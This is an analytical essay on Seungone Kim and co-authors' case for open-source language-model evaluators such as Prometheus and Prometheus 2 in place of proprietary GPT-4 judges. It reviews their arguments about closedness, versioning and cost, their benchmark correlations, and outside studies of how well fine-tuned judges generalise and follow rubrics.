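# Seungone Kim's case for open-source evaluators over proprietary GPT-4 judges

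## What Kim argues against GPT-4 as a judge

Anyone building a language model needs a way to grade what it writes. A program can check the answer to a sum, but a letter or an explanation can be good in many ways, and for years researchers mostly relied on people to grade such answers. In 2023 many of them switched to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, which seemed to give marks close to those of human graders. That October, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) called this practice the "de facto standard" in *Prometheus* and argued that research should not depend on it. They offered a substitute, also called Prometheus, which anyone could download and run.

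Seungone Kim, the first author, was then a master's student at KAIST, a South Korean university, and an intern at NAVER AI Lab. Kim is now a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and works mainly on evaluating language models and on AI for science. The first Prometheus paper has eleven authors and its 2024 successor has ten, so Kim makes the case against GPT-4 jointly with co-authors.

### How one model grades another

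Researchers wanted something better than the automatic methods they had before GPT-4, which could give a low score to an answer that meant nearly the same thing as the reference answer. In *Evaluating Language Generators*, a guest lecture at Carnegie Mellon, Kim (2025) gives the example of ROUGE, a metric that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. For a question about what regular exercise is good for, the answer is "Exercise improves mood and health" and the reference answer is "Regular exercise benefits health and mood". Although the two mean nearly the same thing, the answer scores 0.727 out of 1 when ROUGE counts single words and zero when it counts pairs of adjacent words.

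LLM-as-a-judge means asking a language model to evaluate a response. One criterion Kim and colleagues use as an example is whether the response is formal enough to send to one's boss. Suppose an employee has asked a chatbot to draft an email requesting Friday off. A score rubric describes what earns each score for that criterion. A 1 might go to a draft full of slang, a 3 to one that is polite but chatty, and a 5 to one that the employee could send unchanged. A reference answer is a sample email that deserves a 5. The judge receives the request, the draft, the rubric and the reference answer, then writes a short justification followed by a score.

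That is direct assessment: one answer, one score. In pairwise ranking the judge receives two drafts and picks the better one. The criterion matters here too, since a warm, detailed draft and a short, correct one may both count as "helpful" while only one of them suits the boss. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, write the two formats as functions:

- Direct assessment: (i, r, a, e) → (v, s), where s is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5
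- Pairwise ranking: (i, r_m, r_n, a, e) → (v, s), where s is m or n

Here, i is the instruction, r is the response (r_m and r_n when there are two), a is the reference answer, e is the evaluation criterion, v is the written feedback, and s is the decision. In direct assessment, e is the full rubric, but in pairwise ranking it is only the description of the criterion, without the five score descriptions.

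Kim's proposal relies heavily on the reference answer. Without extra material, a judge has to work out what matters in the task and what a good answer would be before it can assess the answer in front of it. The rubric provides the first, and the reference answer provides the second. A model that cannot solve a problem would probably be a poor judge of other models' solutions, and Kim and colleagues hoped to get around this by supplying the solution. This is why they thought a fairly small open model might grade as well as GPT-4.

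### The three charges of 2023

Kim and colleagues object to proprietary judges in general, and GPT-4 was the one most people used. Users can reach a proprietary model only through a company's paid interface (an API), and the company doesn't release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Kim and colleagues list three disadvantages.

**Closed-source nature.** OpenAI does not disclose how GPT-4 works. Kim and colleagues argue that academics therefore cannot work together to improve the judge, because they cannot inspect it, find out why it misgrades some kind of answer and retrain it. They also call fair evaluation "a core tenet in academia" and argue that relying on GPT-4 gives a for-profit company control over it, which raises "concerns about neutrality and autonomy".

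Kim and colleagues do not spell out the conflict of interest, but in their own test sets GPT-4 grades answers from ChatGPT, also an OpenAI product, alongside answers from competitors such as Meta's Llama 2. They give no instance of GPT-4 favouring OpenAI's models. They object to the arrangement itself, so their objection would stand even if every grade so far had been fair.

**Uncontrolled versioning.** A company can update its model whenever it likes, and users have little say. Suppose a laboratory grades one model in March and its successor in September, and the average score rises from 3.6 to 3.9. If the judge also changed in between, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from the new model being better. The laboratory could regrade the old answers with the new judge, but outsiders would need the old judge to check the March score, and the company may have withdrawn it. Kim and colleagues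 cite earlier work by Luiza Pozzobon and others on the same problem in toxicity research, where many groups scored text with a commercial API.

OpenAI did sell dated versions of GPT-4, and Kim and colleagues used two of them, from March and June 2023, as comparisons. Kim's complaint doesn't apply to a dated version as long as OpenAI keeps it running. The third GPT-4 in their comparison illustrates the problem, because it is labeled only "recent" and a reader today cannot tell from that label which model it was.

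Kim and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is prohibitively expensive for universities and researchers on small budgets. They estimate that using it to grade four models, each in four sizes, on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000. Developers would also have to pay repeatedly, because they want to compare versions of a model during development as they try different amounts of training data and different training settings.

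Kim compares using GPT-4 as a judge with running one's own model, not with paying people to do the judging. In their 2024 paper, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found proprietary judges quick and cost-effective.

A company could answer some of these objections without opening its model. It could cut its prices, and the 2023 paper already includes a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, in its comparisons. Kim and colleagues note that this model is relatively inexpensive but still closed and subject to version changes. (It was also a much worse grader in their tests.) A promise to keep old versions available permanently would answer most of the objection about versioning, although users would have to rely on that promise. Only publishing the model would answer the objection that it is closed, so the argument for open judges rather than improved commercial ones has to rest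 on that objection.

In the abstract of *Prometheus* on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper for 2024, Kim and colleagues sum up all three objections by calling GPT-4 "unreliable" for people with large and custom evaluation tasks. They mean that a laboratory cannot count on having the same judge next year at a price it can pay, not that GPT-4 grades badly, though the word could suggest that. In the body of the 2023 paper, they write of GPT-4's "reliability as an evaluator LM due to its superior performance" and use its scores as a standard for measuring other judges.

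### Sending outputs to OpenAI

Kim and colleagues make a fourth argument near the end of the 2023 paper, in a guide for practitioners. Developers might not want to send their models' outputs to OpenAI, because the outputs of a model still in development can reveal what a company is building and how far along it is. A developer that runs the judge on its own machines doesn't have to send those outputs to anyone. Kim and colleagues introduce this point with "Most importantly", which is odd because they leave it out of both the abstract and the introduction's list of arguments against GPT-4.

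I don't expect this to be a problem for an academic group that plans to publish its outputs anyway. But for a company, or anyone whose test questions contain confidential material, it may decide which judge to use, regardless of which is more accurate.

### How the wording changed

In 2024 Kim and colleagues based their case on transparency, controllability and affordability, which roughly correspond to the earlier objections about closedness, versioning and cost. Their argument is much shorter this time. They mention controllability and affordability in a single sentence that cites the 2023 paper, and they give no new price. Most of their introduction concerns the faults of existing open judges, whose scores diverged from human ones and which could usually handle direct assessment or pairwise ranking but not both. By then they seem to have considered the case against GPT-4 made, and the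 quality of the alternatives the remaining obstacle.

The only new argument is that companies do not disclose what they trained their models on, which Kim and colleagues write "compromises both fairness and reproducibility". They do not explain how. Fairness could suffer because a judge trained on one competitor's writing, or on the test questions, might favour some answers for reasons that no outsider could discover. The link to reproducibility is weaker. A researcher can rerun a frozen model without knowing its training data, and knowing the data would not bring back a model that its owner had withdrawn. The 2023 argument, which tied reproducibility to version changes, was better.

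The new standard is also hard for open judges to meet. Kim and colleagues released the models, code and grading data for Prometheus 2, but they built it on Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, two models from the company Mistral. The training data for those base models would have to be known too.

Outside the papers, the team mostly restated its complaints about GPT-4 as advantages of its own judge. The README of the Prometheus code repository describes the judge as open-source, reproducible and inexpensive, which answers the complaints one by one. In *Prometheus-Vision*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe a judge for models that handle images in the same terms, as an alternative to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures. Press coverage followed the 2024 wording. The Decoder's *Open-source model Prometheus 2 can evaluate other language models* reports the team's view that proprietary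 judges lack transparency, are hard to control and cost more than many can afford, and adds independence and fairness to the benefits of the open one.

By contrast, the slides for Kim's lecture, which Kim's CV dates to February 2025, contain no argument against closed judges. Kim lists reproducibility among the properties of a good benchmark, but illustrates it with how scores shift when researchers format a prompt differently or implement the same test in different software. Those problems affect both open and closed models. The limitations of LLM-as-a-judge appear only on a closing slide of topics the lecture did not cover. Kim may have said more than the slides show, and an introductory class is not the place to campaign for open evaluators, so I would not take this as evidence that Kim's view had changed.

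### Two kinds of control

"Control" covers two things in this debate, and GPT-4 offers one of them.

Much of the first paper is about letting users choose the grading criterion, such as formality, humour or cultural sensitivity. Kim and colleagues say that proprietary models such as GPT-4 can grade by these custom rubrics, so the need for them is not a reason to leave GPT-4. Older metrics, judges built around one general notion of preference, and the open models of the time could not. In the team's early experiments, even the largest open model they tried, with 70 billion parameters, did not follow a custom rubric well enough, so they had to train a new open judge.

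GPT-4 may even offer more of this kind of control. Kim and colleagues concede in the 2024 paper that Prometheus 2 can only give a score from 1 to 5 or choose between two answers. A user can ask a proprietary model for a ten-point scale, a ranking of five answers or a checklist, but an open judge trained on one or two formats tends to lose the ability to use others.

The other kind of control is over the evaluation process: which version of the judge runs, whose machines it runs on, who sees the data and whether anyone may modify the model. This is what Kim and colleagues (2023) mean by "control over the whole evaluation process", and a proprietary judge cannot provide it, however well it follows instructions. A laboratory that has downloaded Prometheus can keep the same weights for ten years, and OpenAI cannot update or withdraw them.

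Even so, the independence is incomplete, because Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to make Prometheus. For the first paper, they wrote 50 rubrics by hand, then used GPT-4 to expand these to 1,000 and to generate the 20,000 instructions and 100,000 responses with feedback on which they trained their judge. According to the model card for prometheus-eval's *prometheus-7b-v2.0*, the model has a permissive open-source licence, Apache 2.0, but the model and its training data are also subject to OpenAI's terms of use for the generated data. Users also need reference answers, which Kim and colleagues admit may add to the cost. For two of their own test sets, they had GPT-4 write them. A laboratory that did the same would still be paying OpenAI and sending it the test questions, though it could keep its own model's outputs in-house.

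### Alternative or replacement

Kim's statements differ on how far open judges should replace GPT-4. At the end of the 2023 paper, Kim and colleagues hope to encourage work on open judges "instead of *solely* relying on proprietary LLMs" (their emphasis). On the homepage, in an entry about the NAVER internship, Kim describes the same project as building an open judge that could "potentially replace" GPT-4 evaluation. The team's software is closer to the paper's more modest aim. The group's GitHub organisation, prometheus-eval, advertises its toolkit as a way to evaluate responses with Prometheus and GPT-4 together, and in the package's README it recommends the API option to users who want "more powerful" judges such as GPT-4.

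The difference affects how good an open judge has to be. If the advice is only to stop relying on GPT-4 alone, a somewhat less accurate judge can still be useful, for instance to grade the many intermediate versions of a model during training, or to give a score that other laboratories can reproduce exactly. To replace GPT-4, an open judge would have to agree with human graders about as well as GPT-4 does, including on rubrics and answers unlike those in its training data. Either way, human evaluation is still needed. In the 2024 paper, Kim and colleagues call it "crucial" to use model judges together with human evaluation, which applies to their own judge as much as to OpenAI's.

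## What the Prometheus team's own experiments showed

Kim and various co-authors tested their open judges in four papers between 2023 and 2025. They mostly measured a judge's quality by the Pearson correlation between its scores and the scores that people or GPT-4 gave the same answers. This is a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge that scores at random gets about 0.

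### Training the first Prometheus

Fine-tuning means giving an existing model further training on examples of one task. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat, an open chatbot model from Meta, on the Feedback Collection, a dataset they made with GPT-4. They expanded 50 rubrics to 1,000 by showing GPT-4 four at a time and asking for a new one, then for paraphrases. GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions to suit each rubric, since a rubric about formality would not suit a maths problem. For each instruction, it wrote a reference answer and five more answers to grade.

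To build this dataset, the team gave GPT-4 a score and asked it to write an answer that would earn it, with feedback explaining why, rather than asking it to grade existing answers. This gave them exactly 20,000 answers at each score, so the judge had no reason to learn that some scores are more common than others. They also asked GPT-4 to give every answer the same number of sentences as the reference answer, because otherwise a judge might learn to reward length.

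### The comparison with human graders

The 13-billion-parameter Prometheus's scores correlated with human graders' scores at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Kim and colleagues concluded that Prometheus was on par with GPT-4 when it had a rubric and a reference answer.

However, the test had only 45 items, each with its own rubric. With so few, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.897 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, which is too wide to tell whether Prometheus or GPT-4 is the better judge. The test is still enough to show that both were far better than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

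The team also left out all maths and coding questions, explaining that GPT-4 was still hard to beat on those. In one example from the paper, a chatbot had to write a C++ program that counts how often a particular word appears in a file, but its program counted every word. GPT-4 spotted the bug and gave the program a 3, while Prometheus called it correct and gave it a 5.

For larger tests, the team used GPT-4's scores as the standard instead of human scores. Vicuna Bench and MT Bench each have 80 chatbot prompts, for which the team wrote rubrics by hand. FLASK has 200 prompts and 12 broader rubrics. Feedback Bench is the team's own test set, and the figures below cover only the part with 50 new rubrics.

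| Judge | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK | Feedback Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, untuned | 0.211 | -0.020 | 0.265 | 0.450 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 | 0.563 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 | 0.860 |
| GPT-4, grading again | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 | 0.743 |

Fine-tuning clearly worked, and Prometheus also beat the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama on every benchmark, at a fifth of the size. But its correlations on the first three benchmarks were moderate, and GPT-4's repeated scores correlated far more closely with each other. A Llama model that the team fine-tuned on FLASK's own data did better on FLASK than Prometheus did (0.517).

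The 0.860 on Feedback Bench is an in-domain result, which favors Prometheus because the team built the test in the same way as the training data. The "correct" score is again the one GPT-4 was aiming for when it wrote the answer. When GPT-4 graded the same answers afresh, its scores had a correlation of only 0.743 with those targets. After training on 100,000 examples, Prometheus predicted the targets better than GPT-4 did. Kim and colleagues call this win "natural".

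The moderate correlations are hard to square with the headline result. If two judges both agree closely with the same people, they must also agree fairly closely with each other. Where the judges' correlations with the human scores are r₁ and r₂, their correlation with each other is at least

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

On the 45 items, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, and GPT-4's had 0.882. If the team compared both judges with the same human scores, the judges' correlation with each other on those items must have been at least 0.58. Across all of Vicuna Bench and MT Bench it was only about 0.47, so under that assumption the 45 items must have been easier to agree on than those benchmarks as a whole. That isn't surprising, since the 45 included Feedback Bench items and no maths or code. The 0.897 figure is probably a fair guide to how Prometheus grades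 ordinary chat answers when it has a good reference answer, but not to how it grades in general.

The human graders also compared the judges' written feedback, and preferred Prometheus's to GPT-4's 59% of the time. They mostly rejected GPT-4's feedback for being too general and Prometheus's for being too critical. They didn't always prefer the more accurate feedback. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot was asked which direction Suresh is facing if he stands facing a pole just after sunrise and its shadow falls to his right. The answer is south, but the chatbot said east. GPT-4's feedback gave the correct direction, while Prometheus's said west. The grader still rejected GPT-4's feedback as too abstract.

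### Removing the rubric and the reference answer

To find out which parts of the recipe mattered, Kim and colleagues trained versions of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter judge with one part missing.

| Version of Prometheus 7B | Feedback Bench | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without rubric | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without reference answer | 0.626 | 0.349 |
| Without written feedback | 0.673 | 0.413 |

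Every part helped. The team calls the reference answer the most important, and on Feedback Bench it clearly was. On Vicuna Bench, the fairer test, removing the rubric did almost as much damage as removing the reference answer. The reference answer may look especially useful on Feedback Bench because GPT-4 wrote both the references and the answers to grade, so the best answers probably resemble the reference.

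These results support the team's reliance on reference answers. They also mean that a user who has none should expect worse grading than the headline results suggest.

### Merging two judges into Prometheus 2

The team designed the first Prometheus only for direct assessment. Kim and colleagues wanted its successor to also pick the better of two answers, so they made a second dataset, the Preference Collection. They paired the five answers to each instruction in the Feedback Collection, which gives ten pairs per instruction and 200,000 in total. The answer with the higher target score counted as the better one, and GPT-4 wrote new feedback comparing the two.

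The obvious next step would be to train one model on both datasets. Instead, the team trained two copies of the same base model, one on each dataset, and then averaged their weights. In the simplest version, linear merging, the formula is

θ_final = α × θ_d + (1 − α) × θ_p

where θ_d stands for the weights of the direct-assessment judge, θ_p for those of the pairwise judge, and α for a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. If α is 0.5, every weight in the final model is halfway between the two. The final models use a variant called DARE-Linear, which first discards a random share of the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights and scales up the rest.

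Merging two judges, each trained on one dataset, worked better than training a single judge on both. With Mixtral-8x7B as the base model, the merged judge had an average correlation of 0.670 with GPT-4 on three direct-assessment benchmarks, compared with 0.595 for joint training and 0.625 for training on direct assessment alone. Merging two judges trained on the same format did not help, so the benefit seems to come from combining the two formats. Kim and colleagues admit they can't fully explain why.

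The Prometheus team chose DARE-Linear from six merging methods by comparing scores on the same benchmarks they report, which inflates the results a little. The effect can't be large, because plain linear merging scored almost as well.

### Halving the gap to GPT-4

Unlike the first paper, the second has a large comparison with human scores. In the table below, the FLASK column gives correlations with human graders. The other columns give the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the same answer as people did, excluding ties. Auto-J is an earlier open judge from another team, and Auto-J Eval is its in-domain test.

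| Judge | FLASK | MT Bench | HHH Alignment | Auto-J Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, untuned | 0.420 | 71.42 | 77.38 | 73.50 |
| Auto-J | 0.473 | 69.12 | 75.57 | 76.64 |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 0.555 | 71.96 | 85.52 | 79.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.573 | 77.65 | 94.57 | 82.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.679 | 79.90 | 90.95 | 83.12 |

Kim and colleagues write that Prometheus 2 halved the gap between open judges and GPT-4 on FLASK. The first Prometheus had a correlation of 0.449 on FLASK, 0.230 below GPT-4. Prometheus 2 improved on this by 0.106, closing 46% of the gap, so "halving" is a reasonable rounding. But the team describes 0.449 as the previous best, although its own table gives Auto-J 0.473. Prometheus 2 closed only 40% of the gap between Auto-J and GPT-4. It had almost caught up with Claude 3 Opus, a proprietary model from Anthropic.

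Some of this progress came from a better base model. Mixtral, with no training as a judge, did nearly as well on FLASK as the first Prometheus.

The team also claims to have at least halved the gap with GPT-4 in pairwise ranking on out-of-domain tests. This is wrong for MT Bench, where Prometheus 2 closed about a quarter of the gap between Auto-J and GPT-4. It beat untuned Mixtral there by only half a percentage point, too small a gain to tell from chance. Training helped far more on the other two pairwise tests, where it closed 60% and 67% of the gap between untuned Mixtral and GPT-4.

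Prometheus 2 depends on reference answers more in some tests than in others. On FLASK, its correlation with human scores fell from 0.555 to 0.411 when the team removed the reference answers, while GPT-4's fell only from 0.679 to 0.616. Untuned Mixtral had a correlation of 0.377 without them, so most of the benefit of the training was lost. On BiGGen Bench, a newer test, Prometheus 2's correlation fell about as little as GPT-4's.

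### Five judges on BiGGen Bench

The team built that newer test to cover a much wider range of work. *The BiGGen Bench* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) presents 765 items across 77 tasks, such as travel planning, legal reasoning and using a search engine, and each item has its own rubric. The paper won best paper at NAACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. The team had five judges grade the answers of 103 models, and collected human scores for about 3,200 of those answers.

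The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo agreed best with people, at 0.623, followed by an earlier GPT-4 at 0.597 and Claude 3 Opus at 0.578. Prometheus 2 came last at 0.471. A co-author's post for LG AI Research, Lee (2025), in *[NAACL 2025 Best Paper Award] BiGGen Bench*, describes Prometheus 2 as comparable to GPT-4 in quality, but it was not comparable on this benchmark.

The fifth judge, Prometheus-2-BGB, did much better, with a correlation of 0.577. Kim and colleagues describe it in an appendix on their attempts to raise an open judge to GPT-4's level. They first ran Prometheus 2 several times on each answer and took the most common score. Three runs raised its correlation from 0.471 to 0.502, and five runs added almost nothing more.

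Their second method was to train the judge further on GPT-4's scores. A laboratory could pay for GPT-4 to grade answers to its usual test questions for a while, then train its own judge on those grades. The team used 50,490 of GPT-4's scores on BiGGen Bench to train Prometheus-2-BGB. With three runs per answer, it reached 0.607, slightly above the GPT-4 version that had supplied its training scores.

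This comparison favours the open judge, though, because Prometheus-2-BGB was trained on the same questions and rubrics. According to the appendix, its training data excluded answers from the four models whose answers people graded, but the paper's list of models that supplied training answers includes three of the four. If the list is right, the judge was trained on GPT-4's scores for many of the answers in the test.

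For the human scores on everything except the multilingual tasks, the team accepted only crowd workers whose scores on four trial items had a correlation of at least 0.6 with GPT-4's. This probably kept out careless graders, but it also kept out careful ones who disagreed with GPT-4, which biases the comparison toward GPT-4 and any judge trained on its output.

The result on FLASK is more convincing because the new training data came from BiGGen Bench, not FLASK. Prometheus-2-BGB's correlation with FLASK's human graders was 0.649, up from 0.555 for Prometheus 2 and close to GPT-4's 0.679. This is the team's best evidence that an open judge can nearly match GPT-4.

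BiGGen Bench also supports Kim's emphasis on detailed rubrics. Prometheus-2-BGB with a specific rubric for each item agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 Turbo did with one general rubric. A laboratory with limited money may gain more from writing better rubrics than from paying for a better judge.

### Other languages and newer base models

Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, including Kim, extended the approach beyond English in *M-Prometheus* (2025). They fine-tuned Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, in sizes from 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate examples in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, as well as examples of graded translations, and added these to the original Prometheus data.

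The largest M-Prometheus beat GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on two of four tests. It chose the better answer 77.3% of the time on MM-Eval, a multilingual test that Kim helped to create, compared with 71.9% for GPT-4o. Its rankings of literary translations were also closer to people's than GPT-4o's were. On RewardBench, an English test, it scored 79.7% to GPT-4o's 86.0%, and it trailed by a similar margin on a translated version. It also did worse than the untuned Qwen model on both versions.

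In another experiment, Pombal and colleagues trained different base models on the Prometheus 2 data. Replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy on the translated RewardBench from 64.5% to 78.2%, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.0% with no judge training. Anyone who wants an open judge may therefore need only a better general-purpose model. The specialized training, the team's main contribution, also looks less important, at least for choosing between two answers on tests like this one.

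### The limits of measuring agreement

Pearson correlation doesn't measure how strict a judge is. If a judge gives every answer exactly one point less than people do, its correlation with them is still 1. Strictness matters to a laboratory that wants to know whether its chatbot's emails deserve a 4, though not to one that only wants to know which of its models is best. Kim and colleagues concede that Prometheus may be biased towards harshness.

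A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that a judge will score the same answer the same way twice. Kim and colleagues ran each judge three times and measured its consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement. Prometheus 2 was less consistent than GPT-4 on all three benchmarks, including MT Bench, where its alpha was 0.69 and GPT-4's was 0.83. Its weights were the same in each run, but the team used a setting that adds randomness to the output.

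When judges are measured against GPT-4's scores, a judge scores lower whenever it disagrees with GPT-4, even if GPT-4 is wrong. After its extra training, Prometheus-2-BGB's agreement with GPT-4 rose by about 0.1 on each of Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and FLASK, while its agreement with Claude 3 Opus hardly changed, so it had learned to grade like GPT-4 in particular. Only the human scores on FLASK show that it had also become a better judge.

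Kim and colleagues call their method indirect and accept that it may not be the best. Its biggest weakness for Kim's purposes is that nearly all the rubrics came from the team, GPT-4 or the makers of existing benchmarks, whereas Kim wants people to be able to write their own rubrics and trust the judge to follow them.

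## Outside tests of open judges and of their response to rubrics

Other researchers have tested open judges on tasks that the judges' builders did not choose. Most measured accuracy, and a few also checked whether the judge follows the criterion in its prompt. Small models fine-tuned as judges, such as Prometheus, have often done badly in these tests, while large general-purpose open models that are only prompted to grade have done much better.

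### Fine-tuned judges outside their own benchmarks

The most direct challenge came in March 2024, five months after the first Prometheus paper. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested the fine-tuned open judges Prometheus, Auto-J, JudgeLM and PandaLM. Each had done about as well as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on its own builders' test, so Huang and colleagues tried each judge on the others' tests.

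Prometheus beat GPT-4 on Prometheus's own test, as it had in Kim's experiments. On PandaLM's test, where people had compared pairs of answers, Prometheus agreed with them 29% of the time when it chose between the answers directly, and 45% when it graded each answer separately and the researchers compared the scores. GPT-4 agreed with them 76% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also used LLMBar, which contains pairs of answers in which only one follows the instruction. Four of its five sets are adversarial, meaning that the wrong answer looks better on the surface. In *REIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) give an example of how looks can mislead a judge. The task is to find the most common word in a short text. One answer is a bare list of three words that each occur twice, which is correct. The other is a complete, confident sentence about the word "humans", which occurs only once.

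Random guessing would score 50% on LLMBar. The 7-billion-parameter Prometheus scored 53.0% on the natural set and between 17.4% and 32.6% on the adversarial sets. GPT-4 scored 93.5% on the natural set and between 64.2% and 76.6% on the adversarial sets. Kim and colleagues had never trained the first Prometheus to choose between two answers, which may explain some of its low scores. But the other three judges had that training and also did worse than chance on all four adversarial sets.

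### Whether the criterion makes a difference

Suppose a user has Prometheus grade the formality of the email asking for Friday off, then replaces that rubric with one for brevity. A long, polite draft should now score lower. If its score stays the same, the new rubric isn't affecting the grade.

Huang and colleagues used HaluEval, which checks whether a judge can spot made-up facts, to test whether Prometheus responds to a more specific prompt. On the question-answering part, Prometheus was right 47.9% of the time with a prompt about factual accuracy and 48.9% with its original prompt. GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues concluded that the specific prompt had no effect because Prometheus had lost its general ability to understand instructions.

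They attribute this to fine-tuning on a single task, which they say turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier" that sorts answers into categories by patterns in its training data. To support this, they trained a DeBERTa model, about a twentieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter judge, on Prometheus's data to output only a score, without written feedback. Its correlation with the correct scores on the unfamiliar rubrics in Prometheus's test was 0.813, not far below Prometheus's 0.869. They also trained two larger models on the same data in different ways. The scores from all three models had correlations above 0.95 with one another, but only about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

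This is a serious problem for Kim's proposal, because Prometheus was supposed to improve on earlier open judges mainly by following the user's rubric better. Prometheus's high scores on its own test are also less impressive, because a much smaller model that can't generate text could nearly match them.

However, the DeBERTa result does not show that Prometheus ignores rubrics. A classifier can take a rubric's text as input, and this one did well on unseen rubrics. Showing that Prometheus ignores rubrics requires changing the prompt, and the HaluEval result is only weak evidence of this kind. Prometheus scored close to 50% with both prompts, which could also happen if it interpreted the criterion correctly but could not check the facts.

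Huang and colleagues' results on ToxicChat, a test of spotting toxic conversations, are more informative. Prometheus showed some skill at this task, scoring 77.1% with a prompt about toxicity and 81.2% without one. However, they don't report the same comparison for GPT-4, so it isn't clear how much the specific prompt should have helped. A better experiment would keep the answer fixed, change the rubric, and check whether the judge's score moves in the same direction as people's scores.

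The tests may also be somewhat unfair to Prometheus because HaluEval and ToxicChat require a yes or no, whereas Prometheus gives scores from 1 to 5. Huang and colleagues searched for the cut-off score that worked best, which should have reduced the effect of this mismatch. The mismatch only partly excuses Prometheus's results, since a user who writes a new criterion is also asking for something unlike the training data.

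### Prometheus 2 and its base model

The other obvious reply is that Huang and colleagues tested the first Prometheus, not its successor. Liu and colleagues, from Yale and Salesforce, compared about 40 judges, including the larger Prometheus 2, on four datasets in which people had chosen between two answers. They ran each pair in both orders because judges sometimes favour whichever answer comes first. One dataset, InstruSum, has summaries that must meet a specific requirement. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

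| Judge | LLMBar natural | LLMBar adversarial | MT Bench | InstruSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 83.0 | 37.3 | 76.0 | 64.4 | 65.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, untuned | 80.5 | 58.9 | 73.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| OffsetBias (8B) | 88.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 74.8 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, untuned | 70.5 | 43.6 | 72.5 | 61.7 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, untuned | 94.0 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.5 |
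| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 95.5 | 79.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 97.5 | 84.5 | 79.8 | 81.3 | 85.7 |

Prometheus 2 did far better than its predecessor on the natural set, but it still did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs. Mixtral, the model that Kim and colleagues had started from, scored more than 20 points higher on those pairs, so training it as a judge seems to have made it easier to mislead.

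Liu and colleagues used a simple prompt to ask which output is better, whereas Kim and colleagues intended Prometheus 2 to apply a stated criterion and write feedback before deciding, and trained it to do so. It might have done better in that format, but it would have needed to do a lot better to match Mixtral on the adversarial pairs.

Fine-tuning can avoid this problem. OffsetBias, a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on counterexamples to known biases, scored 36 points higher than its base model on the adversarial set. The answers GPT-4 wrote to specification for Prometheus 2's training data expose a judge to few bad answers that look good.

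Kim and colleagues concede that Prometheus 2 is less flexible than proprietary judges. They suggest that merging in judges trained on more formats might help, but leave this to future work. They also write that open models cannot judge well without being trained to, a claim that soon became outdated. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model Meta released later in 2024, had no special training as a judge, yet its average in Liu and colleagues' comparison was slightly above the older GPT-4's.

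### How the judges' mistakes differ

Accuracy figures don't show what a judge gets wrong. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, looked for systematic differences between people and six judges, using 2,780 answers from BiGGen Bench, the Prometheus team's own benchmark. Their model of a judge's score is

Z_judge = β × Z_human + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

where Z_human is how good people find the answer and each X is a feature of the answer, such as its length. Each γ measures how far that feature pulls the judge's score away from people's. If it is zero, the judge treats the feature as people do. If it is negative, the judge gives less credit for it than people do.

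All six judges undervalued long answers. The figure was -0.39 for GPT-4.1, -0.44 for Selene Mini (an open judge that the company Atla fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B), and -0.74 for Prometheus 2, about the same as for untuned Llama-3.1-8B (-0.78). Prometheus 2 also gave too little credit for good writing, while Selene Mini and GPT-4.1 did not clearly differ from people in how much credit they gave it.

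On this evidence, one fine-tuned open judge had about the same biases as a strong closed model, and Prometheus 2 had larger ones. But the worst figure for length, -0.83, was for GPT-4.1-nano, a closed model, so being proprietary doesn't protect a judge from bias. The comparison is also rough, because each judge scores on its own scale and Prometheus 2 had to work without the reference answers it relies on. On a second dataset, of users' choices between chatbot answers, the figures for Prometheus 2 and Selene Mini were almost the same.

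### Newer specialised judges

Later developers have tried to make fine-tuned judges more flexible by training them on more kinds of task. *Praetor* (Leng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents an open judge that, like Prometheus, takes a separate criterion for each item. It handles both scoring and pairwise comparison in two languages. Its developers report that it beat earlier judge models and general instruction-following models on several benchmarks in their own tests.

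Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, collecting 2.5 million training examples across five tasks, including scoring an answer, choosing between two answers and finding the wrong step in a solution. They had their model judge each example four times, kept one judgment per example that reached the correct verdict, and trained the model on those judgments instead of training it to imitate GPT-4. They then repeated the process with new examples. The resulting judges, called FARE, learn from their own explanations, although some of the correct verdicts still came from other companies' models.

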